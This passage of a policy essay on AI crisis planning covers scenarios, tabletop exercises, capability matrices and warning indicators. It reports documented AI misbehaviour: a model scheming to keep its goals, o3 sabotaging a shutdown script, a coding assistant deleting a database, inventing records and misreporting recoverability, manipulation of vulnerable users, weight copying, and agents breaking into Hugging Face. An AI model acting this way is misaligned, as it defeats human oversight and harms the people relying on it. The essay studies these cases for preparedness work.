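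AI capability is still near the bottom in other kinds of work. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research, and none met its standard for employees on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Slow Burn describes almost exactly this weakness. A single score for AI capability can't represent a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis but does disappointing work as a research assistant.

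Take-Off, the scenario at the top of the range, may set its date too late. In it, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that this will happen before 2028. The update also says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If that is right, a department that uses Take-Off as its extreme case is allowing itself at least a year too long to prepare.

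But these forecasts change quickly too. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. The project shortened its timelines slightly in its next update, and then sharply in November. A planner who adopted its dates in January would have had to revise the plan repeatedly within the year.

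The scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* have had mixed results. In the Plateau scenario, developers train models on well over 10^27 operations by mid-2026, but progress stalls anyway. At Anthropic, at least, models kept improving on much less computing power than that. The Take-off scenario did better. In it, AI software engineering leaps forward in February 2026, with agents doing in hours what had taken teams days.

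After nearly three years, the UK office rewrote all its evidence and every narrative but kept the original uncertainties with small changes. Who controls the best models, whether they stay under control, and whether countries cooperate are still open questions. A government could therefore keep the framework for years and update the dates and AI capability levels whenever a real system passes the bottom of the scenarios' range. The first UK set became public only in April 2025, well over a year after the office finished it, which is a long time in this field.

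### Whether scenarios need probabilities

The Government Office for Science says the likelihood of its scenarios is outside the scope of its report, and argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about each possibility rather than rank them. Both reasonably fear that a minister will stop reading a scenario marked as 10% likely.

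Assigning probabilities to the UK scenarios also raises technical problems. Probabilities are easiest to use when the outcomes don't overlap and cover every case, but these scenarios overlap, and the Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix them. The scenarios also assume that the UK adopts no new policy before 2030, which the office itself called implausible, so taken literally, each has a probability close to zero.

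J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for running forecasting tournaments, proposed a way around this in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). They suggested keeping the scenarios, deriving a set of questions with checkable answers from each, and asking skilled forecasters for the odds on those questions. One question might be whether the best open-weight model will be within three months of the best closed one at the end of 2027. A "yes" is much more likely if the world is heading toward Open Frontier than toward Transformation Economy. As forecasters update their odds, officials can see which scenario the world is approaching without anyone having to estimate the probability of a whole scenario.

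Whether officials need the odds depends on the decision. Suppose a ministry can afford either a law on testing before release or better defences for hospitals and banks. The law prevents 60 units of harm if a few companies control the best models, and 10 if open models catch up. The defences prevent 30 either way. If p is the probability of a concentrated market, the law is better when

60p + 10(1 − p) > 30,

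that is, when p is above 40%. If the defences prevented 65 units in both cases, they would win at any p, and the ministry could ignore the argument about probabilities. It can't in the first case. If it chooses the law, it is betting that p is above 40%, whether or not anyone writes the number down.

The 2026 report implies odds of this kind without stating them. It does not rank its scenarios, but one of its key findings is that the frontier AI market "is expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030". In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, so the office evidently considers that part of it unlikely. The health department likewise gave the slowdown scenarios no weight in its exercise. Readers could at least dispute these judgements if they were stated as probabilities.

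Scoblic and Tetlock seem to have the better argument when a choice depends on the odds, provided that officials assign probabilities to specific questions or to the three broad trajectories. These probabilities will be rough, as the AI Futures Project's 35–65% range shows, but the ministry in the example only needs to judge whether p is above or below 40%.

### Stories that seem too likely

Each added detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. Readers rarely do this calculation, and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1983 that even professional forecasters could rate a detailed chain of events as more likely than one of its own parts. The UK report asks its readers to suspend disbelief, at least to some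 extent, and they may not go back to doubting the scenario afterwards, which is Nordmann's complaint about the lost "if".

Writers of scenario sets can argue that several conflicting stories make readers less likely to treat any one as a forecast, because they can't believe all of them. A single story like *AI 2027* lacks that safeguard, and the year in its title can make it look more like a forecast.

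The arithmetic can also lead people to underestimate a risk, because the probability of one story is only a lower limit on the probability of its outcome. If multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a story about losing control of AI gives 2%, that is the chance of losing control in exactly that way. If there were ten other ways, each with the same chance and no overlap, the total would be 22%. The story is useful for examining how loss of control could happen.

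### Stories of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance at the University of Cambridge, makes a different objection in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that there is little evidence that China is in an all-out race with the US to build superintelligent AI. He also argues that belief in such a race could bring one about, because American officials who believe in it will resist safety rules that might slow their companies, and Chinese officials who see this will speed up in response.

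Scenario writers are open to this criticism. Rivalry drives the plots of *AI 2027* and Take-Off. Only one of the ten scenarios in the two UK sets, Augmented Growth, scores above 3 on global cooperation. The office added it in 2026, partly to balance risks with opportunities, so none of the five scenarios in the 2023 set showed a cooperative future.

One reply is that these stories are warnings. Nobody who reads Take-Off would want to win its race, because the prize is an AI system that its owners can't control. But an official who reads such a warning may still conclude that their country should move faster. Another reply is that the competition is real, whatever its exact goal. The US restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and a government that refused to plan for rivalry would be ignoring visible evidence of it. Both replies justify including a race in the set of scenarios, but not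 leaving out futures in which rivals hold back.

The Centre for Future Generations changed its scenarios in response to criticism. It first assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but after hearing from its experts, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, it added an ending in which the powers settle into a long standoff. It kept its rule that an escalating race happens only if AI can automate research. That rule excludes the case Ó hÉigeartaigh worries about most, in which governments race because of what they believe about each other. In the late 1950s, many American politicians wrongly thought the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and this belief helped to justify a large American build-up.

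Officials can check for this problem when they use a scenario. The Government Office for Science recommends asking how someone in another part of the world would read it. For Take-Off, that means asking Chinese specialists whether Beijing would act as the scenario assumes, and writing another version if they think it wouldn't.

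## Turning scenarios into preparations

A government can use its scenarios to stress-test policies, work out what it would need to be able to do in a crisis, and rehearse its response.

### Stress-testing a policy

A stress test needs a pass mark. When the US Federal Reserve tested the largest American banks in 2009, it asked whether each would still have enough capital after a recession deeper than forecasters expected. AI policies rarely come with such a number, so officials have to write down what a policy should achieve before they look at the scenarios, or they can call almost any outcome a success.

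Some members of Congress want to require a kill switch on advanced AI. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that the idea has support in both parties and from some companies, but that experts question whether anyone could turn off all AI systems. A stress test can show where their doubt applies. Suppose the pass mark is that the system stops within an hour of the order and nobody loses an essential service. Four invented scenarios might give these results:

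| Scenario | Does the system stop? | Does anyone lose an essential service? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's AI agents misbehave inside its own data centre | Yes | No |
| The agents have copied the model to rented servers abroad | Only the original | No |
| Criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers | No | No |
| A faulty model schedules operations in most hospitals | Yes | Yes, for days |

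The switch stops everything only if the operator still controls every copy. Legislators could fix the hospital case by requiring hospitals to keep a manual fallback. No wording of the law would fix the cases of the escaped and published models, because the copies are on computers that the operator doesn't run. Congress might still pass the bill, but it would know it had to deal with those models by other means.

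The result also depends on which scenarios the testers choose. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the preparations failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the government has since widened its approach to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. That is a better way to choose scenarios, because planners who vary the features of a threat don't have to predict which specific threat will occur.

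### Planning for what a government must be able to do

In capability-based planning, planners start from a crisis and work out what a government would need to handle it. This can reveal gaps that a stress test would miss, because a stress test only examines policies that somebody has already proposed. For example, if an unreleased frontier model copied itself to rented cloud servers, planners would ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it should consult, and what legal powers it would need to shut the servers down. They can answer these questions without estimating how likely the event is.

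Defence planners have long worked this way. Mengesha and colleagues, a team at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, applied the method to AI in August 2026. They took four classes of threat and chose three yes-or-no features, or axes, for each:

| Threat class | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself recursively? |
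| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have the authority to use AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological weapons | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have the authority to use AI this way? | Do only a few actors have the AI? |
| Cyberattack | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do only a few actors have the AI? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

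Three axes give eight combinations, and the team looked for a published scenario to fit each, choosing the most severe where several fitted. Eight scenarios in each of four classes would make 32, but the full rating matrix has 28, so some combinations evidently had no scenario.

The team then listed 65 response capabilities. Each one pairs a function with a target, such as "contain" with "deployment", which means cutting off a model that is already in use. Crossing 65 response capabilities with 28 scenarios gives 1,820 pairs to judge. For each pair, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

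- **Applicable (A):** does the scenario create a need for this response capability?
- **Deployable (D):** could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- **Necessary (N):** would the response fail without it, because nothing could realistically replace it?

The rater also scores effectiveness (E) and externalities (X) from 1 to 3. Effectiveness runs from no noticeable difference to a change in the course of the crisis. Externalities run from only money and effort spent to severe harm, such as damage that lasts for years after the government stops. Each scenario has its own severity (S), where 1 is a national crisis, 2 a global catastrophe and 3 a threat to human existence.

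Timing makes these judgements harder, because shutting down a data centre might end a crisis in the first hour but achieve nothing a week later. The raters therefore divide each scenario into points in time and find the earliest one at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know it should act, and the action could reach its target. They score effectiveness and externalities at that point.

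To turn the ratings into priorities, a government picks a decision rule and counts the share of scenarios in which a response capability satisfies it:

| Rule | Condition | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A and E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2 | Whatever helps in many futures without severe harm |
| Decisive-only | E = 3 and X ≤ 2 | Whatever changes the course of the crisis |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2 and X = 1 | Whatever helps at a cost in money and effort alone |
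| Load-bearing | N and E ≥ 2 | Whatever has no substitute |
| Worst-case | N and E ≥ 2 and S = 3 | Whatever has no substitute in the severest scenarios |

The paper also describes a looser form of insurance against disaster that includes global catastrophes (S ≥ 2). The name "no-regret" is too strong, since X = 2 allows significant harm to third parties. None of the rules uses the Deployable gate, which identifies the priorities that the government has to prepare in advance.

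### A small example

The example table gives made-up ratings for three response capabilities in four scenarios. The first number in each cell is effectiveness and the second is externalities. A dash means the scenario creates no need for the capability.

| Response capability | Rogue agents spread from a data centre | Criminals attack hospitals with an open-weight model | Terrorists design a pathogen with AI | A company uses its AI to manipulate an election |
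|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring agencies and companies together | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Cut off the model | 3, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Restore services from backups | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | – | – |

Bringing people together helps in all four crises, so it scores 4 out of 4 under the no-regret rule. Cutting off the model and restoring services each score 2. Under the decisive-only rule, cutting off the model scores 2, restoring services scores 1, and bringing people together scores 0 because it doesn't end any of the crises.

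If planners add four more scenarios in which criminals attack hospitals, with the same ratings as the existing one, restoring services rises to 5 out of 8 under the decisive-only rule, while cutting off the model falls to 2 out of 8. The ranking reverses even though nobody has changed a rating or estimated a probability. Mengesha and colleagues accept this weakness. Unweighted results depend on how many scenarios of each kind are in the set, but attaching weights would mean going back to prediction.

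### What the pilot found

In the pilot, institutional mobilisation (getting the right bodies to act) and joint international action ranked highest under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Under that rule, cutting off a deployed model ranked highest, qualifying in nine of 28 scenarios, while institutional mobilisation qualified in one.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rankings stay this stable, a government could start preparing before it has settled how much risk it will accept. However, the rules overlap a good deal. Four of the five count anything that helps at least partly, so a response capability that helps a little everywhere will tend to do well under all four. The fifth rule sets a stricter standard of effectiveness, and it is the only one that changed the order.

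One of the rating conventions probably favours coordination too. Raters assumed that any other capability a response relies on was already in place. Mobilisation relies on almost all the others, so they judged it as if the agencies it called in had the tools they needed. A government that followed the ranking too literally might set up an excellent crisis committee but have no response capabilities for it to use.

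The team judged that a government would generally have to prepare in advance all but one of the 13 response capabilities it rated. Existing institutions could improvise more of the response to biological and cyber threats than to loss of control or concentration of power. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable. If each of those 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be 0.9^12, or about 28%. If this is right, partial preparation for loss of control would help little, and prevention should get a larger share of the funding.

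The evidence for this is thin, as the team acknowledges. It rated only 13 of the 65 response capabilities, each at most twice. The team also assembled the scenarios and did the ratings itself instead of using a panel of outside experts. By the team's coding, every scenario fits at least two of the UK government's five worlds for 2030, but the scenarios fit Take-Off much better than Slow Burn. The pilot shows that a small group can build such a matrix, but the rankings are best treated as an illustration.

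One of its recommendations is that governments name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and check in advance which companies and foreign regulators they could call on. This advice hardly depends on the ratings, because both steps take few resources and an official who has to find out during an attack who is in charge will lose time.

### Two national lists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security wrote 15 planning scenarios, including a nuclear bomb in a large city and an influenza pandemic, and drew up a national list of 36 capabilities in which responders should be proficient. *The National Preparedness System* (Bea, 2005) explains that the scenarios were meant to find the full range of things responders might need, not to identify likely events.

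Twelve of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, which is the problem of the repeated hospital attacks on a national scale. The skew mattered because local governments would have to meet the new standards to keep receiving federal preparedness funds, for which Congress had provided about $3.6 billion in 2005. Bea reports a concern that terrorism would displace local priorities, especially natural disasters. The skew does less harm where one capability serves both purposes, since a hospital that can treat hundreds of people after a bombing can also treat them after an earthquake. It does more harm where a town buys nerve gas detectors instead of flood barriers.

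A list can also outlast the threats that shaped it. The 2007 version had 37 response capabilities, and the *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* later matched each one to a new set of "core capabilities". Mengesha and colleagues complain that the scenarios of the mid-2000s kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed. AI planners would have to revise their lists much sooner.

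The UK's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covers 23 response capabilities. Officials compared each with the demands of the government's reasonable worst-case scenarios. For the first time, the government set up a dedicated red team to challenge the assessment. The Cabinet Office reports that departments are now dealing with "systemic findings", but it hasn't published them.

Because the UK assessment starts from the risks on the national register, it should avoid the American bias towards one kind of attacker. But the government treats AI as a chronic risk, so an AI crisis may enter the assessment only through another entry, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Officials prepared for that attack may be able to restore the power supply but not stop an AI system that keeps attacking it. The Cabinet Office is reviewing its risk method, with changes due from 2027, and is considering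 several scenarios for each risk. That would be a chance to add a scenario in which an AI system attacks and nobody controls it.

### How an exercise works

A list may show that an agency has the power to shut down a data centre, but a tabletop exercise can test whether the official on duty would dare to use it. Players take roles such as interior minister, police chief or company executive. They receive a briefing and make moves, which may be orders, requests, public statements or a decision to wait. A facilitator or a separate team of referees, called a white cell, decides what each move achieves. The organisers then introduce new events, known as injects. For instance, they might announce halfway through a discussion about closing a data centre that two hospitals depend on it.

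Afterwards the group reviews what happened. The review matters at least as much as the game, because each problem the game exposes, such as nobody knowing whom to call, needs a named person to fix it by a deadline. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government plan for AI contingencies, hold regular exercises with companies and non-profits, and set up a permanent process for learning from real incidents.

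Exercises vary greatly in the time and preparation they require. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, distinguish three sizes of exercise. In a decision game, players respond to a prompt for an hour or two, and their choices usually have no effect on the story. A tabletop exercise takes more preparation, and players' choices can change the story. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan. Almost all the published AI exercises are tabletops.

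### Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play, two as states and two as technology companies. In each turn, a team decides how to spend its AI research effort and chooses up to two policy actions of any kind. This limit forces players to choose what to pay attention to, as real ministers must. Teams commit to their moves before they know what the others have done, and they can keep moves secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, using each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

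The same patterns kept appearing. Companies raced each other, and they stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Players formed blocs along national lines, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. Government policy was slow and mostly reactive. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, which players found difficult even after signing an agreement.

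It is doubtful how far these results apply to the real world. The designers built the game around a race to advanced AI, so the players could be expected to race. The three facilitators also helped design the game, decided what each move achieved and wrote the paper. They filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI or AI governance or were training to, so the moves were better informed but are a poor guide to how an ordinary cabinet would behave.

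The facilitators also report that running the games made them much more worried about a race. They may have learned something from watching hundreds of people play, or the story they wrote may have come to seem more likely to them. The games are better evidence of what people fail to agree on under pressure than of whether a race will happen.

### RAND's "Day After" games

RAND ran a game called Robot Insurgency four times over two months starting in spring 2025, and described it in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Each run takes two hours, and players don't need to prepare. Between 10 and 16 people act as the senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser.

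In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The players must advise the president. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread around the world and begun to take over factories. The players advise the president again and review their first answer.

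The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to stop Beijing from moving on Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI system, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread further. They thought doing both would be very difficult, so they asked for faster ways to trace an attack and looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

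Players also found that they didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk or whether the government could shut down selected systems without shutting down everything. They wanted communications that an AI system couldn't compromise, backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel for talking to Beijing about rogue AI. In two of the runs, players discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy robots that might be dangerous.

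Attribution ranked first partly because the organisers withheld the attacker's identity, but a real case suggests that the problem also occurs in practice. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company didn't notice until after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). An outside investigator in those first days could easily have suspected a foreign state.

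Across the four runs of the game, current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. Junior analysts can spot a missing plan as well as anyone, but their choices are weaker evidence of what a cabinet secretary would do. RAND intends to repeat the game with changes, such as letting players trace the attack quickly. If the players' advice then improves, RAND will have a stronger case for recommending that the government fund the ability to trace attacks quickly.

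### Exercises by governments

In June 2024, the US government held its first exercise with companies on an attack against AI systems, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that participants concluded such an attack would need a different response plan from an ordinary hack.

In April 2026 the US Army held its second AI tabletop exercise. Fourteen companies attended, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, along with officers from the military's cyber commands. They worked through a fictional crisis in the Indo-Pacific and discussed how AI agents could help fend off continuous cyberattacks. They also discussed how to lure and deceive an enemy's AI agents, and which defences could run without people. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), the Army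 planned to field and test AI tools after the exercise, in trials that could take as little as 30 days.

The exercise had a clearer follow-up than most, but the Army had invited the companies to advise it on where to invest, and many of them sell the kind of product it was considering. The companies know the technology better than the Army does, but they are unlikely to recommend spending the money on training or on replacing old equipment. The Army could guard against this by having the conclusions reviewed by people who have nothing to sell.

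Elected politicians have also taken part. In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives considered how to respond to simulated AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). They knew who the enemy was, whereas RAND's players struggled most when they didn't know. Legislators who practise only the Taiwan scenario may therefore learn to blame China too quickly.

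### The companies' rehearsals and a sceptic

Curi reported in October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately working through the aftermath of an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. They were preparing for the public and political revolt that would follow. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI told her that it runs "preparedness exercises" and doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

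The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Curi writes that the executives know regulation can't pass now but want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. A company has good reason to think about this, but the purpose differs from RAND's, because a company could handle the politics of a blackout well without doing anything to shorten it.

Sean Lawson, who writes about cybersecurity policy, argues in *The Day After 2* (2026) that such scenarios follow a script American cyber policy has used for thirty years. Experts present catastrophe as inevitable, expect the public to panic, and assume that the government will act only afterwards unless the scenario frightens officials into acting first. Journalists then treat the exercise as evidence of the threat. RAND was running "day after" games about cyberspace in the 1990s, and in one of them Iran launched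 devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson notes that in the current, real war with Iran, cyberattacks have been the least effective part of Iran's response.

Lawson compares the companies' exercises to marketing, because the companies use them to tell Congress a story they want it to hear. He doesn't reject planning, and he agrees that governments should prepare for events they can't predict.

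His historical point deserves some weight. Suppose someone knew only that thirty years had passed without a cyberattack on the scale these exercises describe. A simple rule for estimating the chance of an unprecedented event, (0 + 1)/(30 + 2), puts the chance of one in the next year at about 3%. The insiders who expect a major event within a year need strong evidence that the past is no longer a good guide.

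In the 1990s the attackers in these games were imaginary, but AI agents have now carried out a real multistep break-in. Axios cites a report that the agents' attack on Hugging Face took hours, while a human hacker would have needed weeks. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. These attacks make the 3% look too low, but neither cut off power or water, so they don't show that a catastrophe is a year away.

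An exercise can also be useful even if the event is unlikely. RAND's players learned that they would need opposite policies for a Chinese attack and a rogue AI system, which holds whether the chance is 3% or 50%. Lawson's criticism applies more strongly to the companies. They haven't published their scenarios or findings, so outsiders can't tell whether they are rehearsing how to restore a service or how to defend themselves in a hearing. RAND published its scenario, its mix of players and its funders. The funders include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, long-standing supporters of work on AI risk. RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings, but readers can take the connection into account.

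### Asking insurers for a price

Exercises produce lists of things to buy but rarely estimates of what a disaster would cost. Daniel Carpenter suggests a way to produce them in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (2026). The US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, under a programme in which it shares the largest losses with them. Carpenter wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks.

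The government might describe an AI-enabled attack that shuts down a large cloud provider for three days and ask every insurer what it would have to pay. Each insurer knows only its own policies, so only the government would see the total. It might discover that thousands of insured firms depend on the same provider, or that many policies exclude such an attack and leave the firms to bear the loss.

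Putting a price on a scenario also helps a government choose preparations. Suppose the insurers' estimates add up to $10 billion, and backup systems costing $200 million would halve the loss. The backups would save $5 billion if the attack happened, so they are worth buying if the chance of the attack during their lifetime is above 4%. The government still has to judge whether the chance is that high, but it can use the insurers' estimates of the loss instead of guessing.

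Insurers could price some AI threats much more easily than others. They have years of claims from ordinary cyberattacks, but none from an AI system that keeps attacking after its operators try to stop it. Their estimates would also include only the losses they cover. A ministry could add uninsured damage to the insurers' total for a cloud failure, but if a company used AI to manipulate an election, there might be no insurance claims to start from.

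## Warning signs and the decision to act on them

A government that has rehearsed a response still has to decide when to use it. Officials can make part of that decision before a crisis by choosing indicators and thresholds.

### From a threat to something observable

Analysts choose an indicator by working backwards. They state the threat, trace the steps that would lead to it, and look for something they could observe at each step. "AI-enabled cyberattack" is too vague to trace. "Criminals use an open-weight model to break into many well-defended companies at once" is specific enough:

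| Step | What officials could observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model can break into a defended network | Results on a simulated network | A real company may be harder to attack |
| An open-weight model catches up | Its score on the same test | Someone has to run the test promptly |
| Someone removes its safeguards | Altered copies on model-sharing sites | Criminals can pass copies around privately |
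| Criminals start using it | Similar break-ins at several firms | The attacks have already begun |

Of the four steps, the first gives the most notice and the last gives the strongest evidence. Officials can watch all four and plan inexpensive responses to the early ones.

An indicator also has to be more common when the threat is real than when it isn't. Newspaper articles about AI hackers would multiply before a wave of attacks, but also after a popular film on the subject, so officials would learn little by counting them.

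### Artificial canaries

The steps in the table form a single chain, but many threats could develop by several routes. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a way to find the milestones that matter most. They named it after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. It has three steps:

1. Ask experts what currently holds the technology back, and turn each limitation into a milestone. The questions should stay within each person's expertise. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack.
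2. Draw a causal graph. Each milestone is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. The experts argue about the arrows and vote if they can't agree.
3. Pick the canaries. These are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that block the way to several others.

Suppose hacking experts draw arrows from "recovers from its own mistakes" to "completes thirty steps in a row", "copes with unfamiliar software" and "avoids detection". They then draw one arrow from each of those three to "breaks into a defended network". Recovering from mistakes is the canary, or early warning sign, because it has the most outgoing arrows.

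Cremer and Whittlestone sketched two uses of the method. In one, on voter manipulation, they suggested interviewing people who run online political campaigns. These campaigners might say that voters stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a bot, which would make language ability the bottleneck. Experts would then map the milestones in language processing and might pick sentiment analysis, the detection of attitudes in text, as a canary.

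The second use of the method was to look for early warnings of an AI system that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts about the obstacles to such a system. The pair drew a graph from the experts' answers and found three candidate canaries: representing the separate features of a thing so that the system can recombine them, storing and reusing memories flexibly, and reasoning about things it can't see, such as intentions. The pair drew this graph by themselves, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

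None of the three canaries would have worked as an alarm, because none came with a test or a threshold. For example, nobody could name the month in which AI acquired flexible memory. The method also depends on a delay between a canary and the advances it makes possible. Language models have since improved at many language tasks at once, which leaves little delay between the milestones on a map like the one for voter manipulation. Cremer and Whittlestone foresaw this problem and suggested adding time estimates to later graphs. They also warned that a good map of what holds AI back could help developers advance it faster.

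The graph does have one clear advantage over a survey of arrival dates, because it can show why experts disagree. If one expert expects a breakthrough in 2028 and another in 2040, they can use the graph to find the arrow they disagree about, and somebody can look for evidence on it.

### Seven signs of losing control

Loss of control has no agreed sequence of steps to trace. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, therefore start from behaviour. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and they borrow a distinction from military intelligence between an indicator and an indication, which is evidence that the thing analysts were watching for has happened. After four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers, two tabletop exercises and a series of interviews, they proposed seven indicators:

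| Indicator | What the AI system does | A documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues its own goals while appearing to comply | Claude 3 Opus rewrote its instructions to keep its existing goals |
| Manipulation | Finds and exploits vulnerable people | Models targeted vulnerable users even when only 2% were vulnerable, and treated the rest normally |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs | A coding assistant deleted a company's live database, then invented over 4,000 user records |
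| Self-preservation | Resists shutdown or correction | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Takes access, permissions or other resources it was not given | None under this label |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learns the wrong goal from its training | A game-playing agent ran to the end of the level, where coins had always been, and ignored coins placed elsewhere |
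| Model and behaviour drift | Becomes less safe over time | ChatGPT's behaviour changed over a few months in 2023 |

The authors state that all seven have already occurred, but they assign none of their eleven groups of cases to unauthorised resource acquisition. Their examples of models copying their weights to outside servers would fit, as would the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The evidence for drift is weak because the ChatGPT study compared two versions that OpenAI released three months apart, so OpenAI's own updates could explain the change.

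Some of the indications would appear even if nobody were losing control of AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code as goal misgeneralisation because researchers found flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files, but human programmers write insecure code too. The shutdown trials are better evidence, although some models resisted less when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. Models are also becoming harder to monitor, which weakens any indicator that depends on reading their reasoning or observing them in tests.

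The authors combine the indicators into a scale of warning levels:

- **Level 0:** no indications anywhere.
- **Level 1:** indications only in research.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree on one indicator.
- **Level 3:** consistent patterns across different uses, or two indicators in the same system.
- **Level 4:** widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment, and measurable harm.
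- **Level 5:** control measures fail and people suffer harm on a large scale.

The coding assistant incident is hard to place on this scale. The authors count three indicators in it, and it also involved concealment and harm, so it meets three of the four conditions for Level 4. Yet they call it isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. Because they don't say whether a case must meet every condition, two officials applying the scale honestly could disagree about whether to call an emergency meeting or just file the report.

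Verma offers a simpler test in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026). At Level 3 people can still reverse the problem, and at Level 4 they may be losing that ability. The coding assistant incident falls below Level 4 on this test because people could restore the data, although the assistant had claimed they couldn't.

The authors warn that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4. Governments would therefore benefit most from responding at Levels 2 and 3, when the evidence is still ambiguous. The scale does not include responses for governments to follow at each level, and the authors take no position on the current level.

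### An alarm that is usually wrong

Suppose there is a 2% chance in any quarter that a real threat is developing. An alarm detects 90% of real threats, but it also goes off in 10% of the quarters without one. In 1,000 quarters there would be 20 real threats, and the alarm would catch 18 of them. It would also go off in 98 of the other 980 quarters. Only 18 of the 116 alarms would be right:

0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 15.5%.

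This alarm can be worth keeping even though most of its warnings are false. Suppose a response costs 1 and averts a loss of 20 if the threat is real. Responding is worthwhile when the probability p of a real threat is above 5%, since 20p is then greater than 1. After an alarm, p is 15.5%, so a response averts 3.1 on average. Over the 1,000 quarters, responding to every alarm would cost 116 and avert 360, while responding every quarter would cost 1,000 and avert 400.

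The 2% is the least reliable number here, because experts disagree most about how likely the threat was before the alarm. They don't have to settle this, though, because responding to this alarm is worthwhile whenever that initial chance is above about 0.6% per quarter. An official who believes it is 1% and another who believes it is 10% should both respond.

Officials can also combine two alarms. If each has the same error rates, and their errors are independent, the results over 1,000 quarters are:

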